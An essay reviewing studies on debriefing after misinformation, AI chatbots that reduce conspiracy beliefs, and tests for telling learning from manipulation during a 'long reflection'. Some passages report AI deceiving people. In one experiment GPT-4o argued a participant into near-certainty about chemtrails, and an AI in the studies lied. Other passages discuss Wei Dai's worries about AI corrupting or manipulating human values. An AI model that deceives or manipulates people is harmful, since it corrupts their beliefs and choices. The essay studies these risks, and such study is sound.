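Researchers who show people falsehoods usually debrief them afterwards, and some have tested whether this works. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) found that misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines raised hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. Among people who had a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than among people who never saw the misinformation. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance, so the debriefing may have had no effect.

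A fuller debriefing, which gave people a detailed fact-check and made them tick a box to affirm that they had seen false information, worked much better. It improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale. People who have just ticked the box may feel obliged to answer consistently, and Clayton and colleagues say others should test whether the change is sincere and lasting.

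Two studies suggest that the effect of a debriefing can last at least for days. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) contacted 1,547 people a week after a detailed debriefing about fake COVID-19 stories and found that false beliefs and false memories had declined. They had debriefed everyone for ethical reasons, so ordinary forgetting may explain some of the decline. In *Unringing the bell*, 52% of participants came to believe in an event that had never happened. The figure fell to 6.8% right after the debriefing and was 8% among those who answered three days later.

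In all these studies, the people making the correction knew exactly which claims were false and had the participants' attention soon afterwards. A campaign that misleads voters doesn't later tell them which of its claims were false.

### People who leave on their own, and people who need an argument

Even so, many people abandon extreme beliefs without a debriefing. The sociologist Eileen Barker, who studied the Unification Church in Britain around 1980, found that about nine in ten people who attended its workshops never joined, and that most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years. Membership was demanding, so members had daily evidence about whether it was good for them. Someone who merely believes that the moon landings were fake has no such evidence, because the belief doesn't make his life worse.

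People who believe a conspiracy theory can still respond to argument. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people told a language model about a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and the model argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal issued an expression of concern after the researchers found inconsistencies in their dataset. The corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, covers 2,044 people in the main analyses and still shows a reduction of about 20%. The reduction remained two months later in the first of the two experiments, the only one that followed people for that long.

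The reduction seems to come from the facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people. The model was about as effective when people knew in advance that it would try to change their minds, when the exchange was presented as a debate, and when it sent a single message instead of holding a conversation. It was much less effective only when it was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

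These results count against the view that holding a false belief prevents its correction. They are less reassuring about whether people would correct themselves, because the participants had agreed to take part in a paid study and were given the counterevidence. The advantage of a conversation may also be temporary. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI dialogue at first corrected misconceptions better than a textbook passage did, but most of the difference had faded after two months. Both groups still did better than a control group.

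### The long reflection

People can correct a mistaken belief about the moon landings by establishing the facts. They have no such agreed facts for the question of what is worth wanting, and some philosophers think humanity's largest decisions will depend on it. William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, once safe from immediate catastrophe, would work out its values before making irreversible choices, such as how to settle other star systems. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord requires only enough confidence in the general direction before each irreversible step, rather than a final answer to every moral question.

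A long reflection would give people time to hear objections and recover from fads. Some persuasion would also wear off by itself, as most of AI's effect on political opinions did within ten months. But if people keep the moral views that most of them find convincing after centuries of debate, they are selecting views for how convincing they are, and the longer they debate, the more arguments they try. Whether this selection favours good views depends on whether any moral arguments are exploits, which nobody knows.

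Wei Dai's two worries about AI apply directly to such a period. One is that well-meaning AI could corrupt people's values by accident, for instance by giving them new powers faster than their moral ideas can adapt. An AI that recognized this danger would need to ask people what they want, but explaining the options could change their answer. If it avoided asking, it might have to guess or do nothing.

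Dai also worries that people will use AI to change one another's values on purpose. He expects those with simple, fixed values to have an advantage, because they can tell their AI to block any message that might change their minds. People who think they still have something to learn can't do this without also blocking messages they need to hear. Dai admitted he might accept manipulating people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to manipulate him. An agreement to ban manipulation would be hard to keep if even someone this worried about it might make exceptions.

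A reader replied to Dai that the problem has no solution if people can never identify the situations in which their values go wrong. If they can, the reader argued, their values as a whole already protect them, and an AI that understood those values would protect them too. The debriefing studies suggest a case in between, in which people miss a mistake at the time but recognize it later with someone else's help. That help protects them only if it comes before they make an irreversible choice.

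### Tests of a legitimate change of mind

A long reflection would need some way to distinguish learning from manipulation without already knowing the right answer. One candidate is to ask whether the person approved the influence beforehand. Self-exclusion is legitimate on this test because the gambler himself asked for the ban. Requiring people to approve a new belief in advance would rule out most moral progress, because few slaveholders would have agreed to become abolitionists, but requiring them to approve only the conversation would rule out very little. In *Just the Facts*, participants who knew the AI's aim changed their minds about as much as those who didn't. Even if knowing the aim did make people more resistant, nothing suggests they would resist only bad arguments.

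Another test is whether the person still approves after hearing the other side. This would catch many one-sided arguments, but the result may depend on which side speaks last. One participant in the conspiracy experiments began 49% confident that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour. He was 99% confident after GPT-4o argued for the theory and 10% confident after the correction. He might well have endorsed his view at each stage. Researchers could improve this test by randomly varying the order. If people end at 40% on average when one side speaks first and at 60% when the other does, the order accounts for the 20-point difference. Equal averages in both orders would not show that the two sides had equally able advocates.

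Agreement among people who started far apart can also be evidence that a change of mind is legitimate when their errors are independent, but people share many of the same weaknesses. Healers in many unrelated cultures drew blood from the sick, for example, and their agreement was no evidence that it worked. Agreement would mean even less if everyone had consulted the same AI. Requiring agreement could also rule out good changes, since people with different values may still disagree after reasoning well.

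The debriefing studies suggest also testing whether a belief survives an honest account of how the person came to hold it. Learning that the AI had lied reversed the average effect of its arguments for conspiracy theories, but knowing the AI's aim did little to weaken its arguments against them. The comparison is imperfect because one group learned about false claims and the other only about a motive. The continued influence effect shows that some false beliefs would pass this test. A true belief might also fail it, for example if a patient rejects sound medical advice after learning that the doctor profits from the treatment.

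Researchers could measure how well these tests work on questions with known answers. They could persuade some people of true conclusions and others of false ones, apply each test, and count how many conclusions of each kind pass. If most of the false conclusions passed a test, it would be a poor guide to moral questions too. Good results would justify more trust in a test, but only if people go wrong about values in roughly the way they go wrong about facts.
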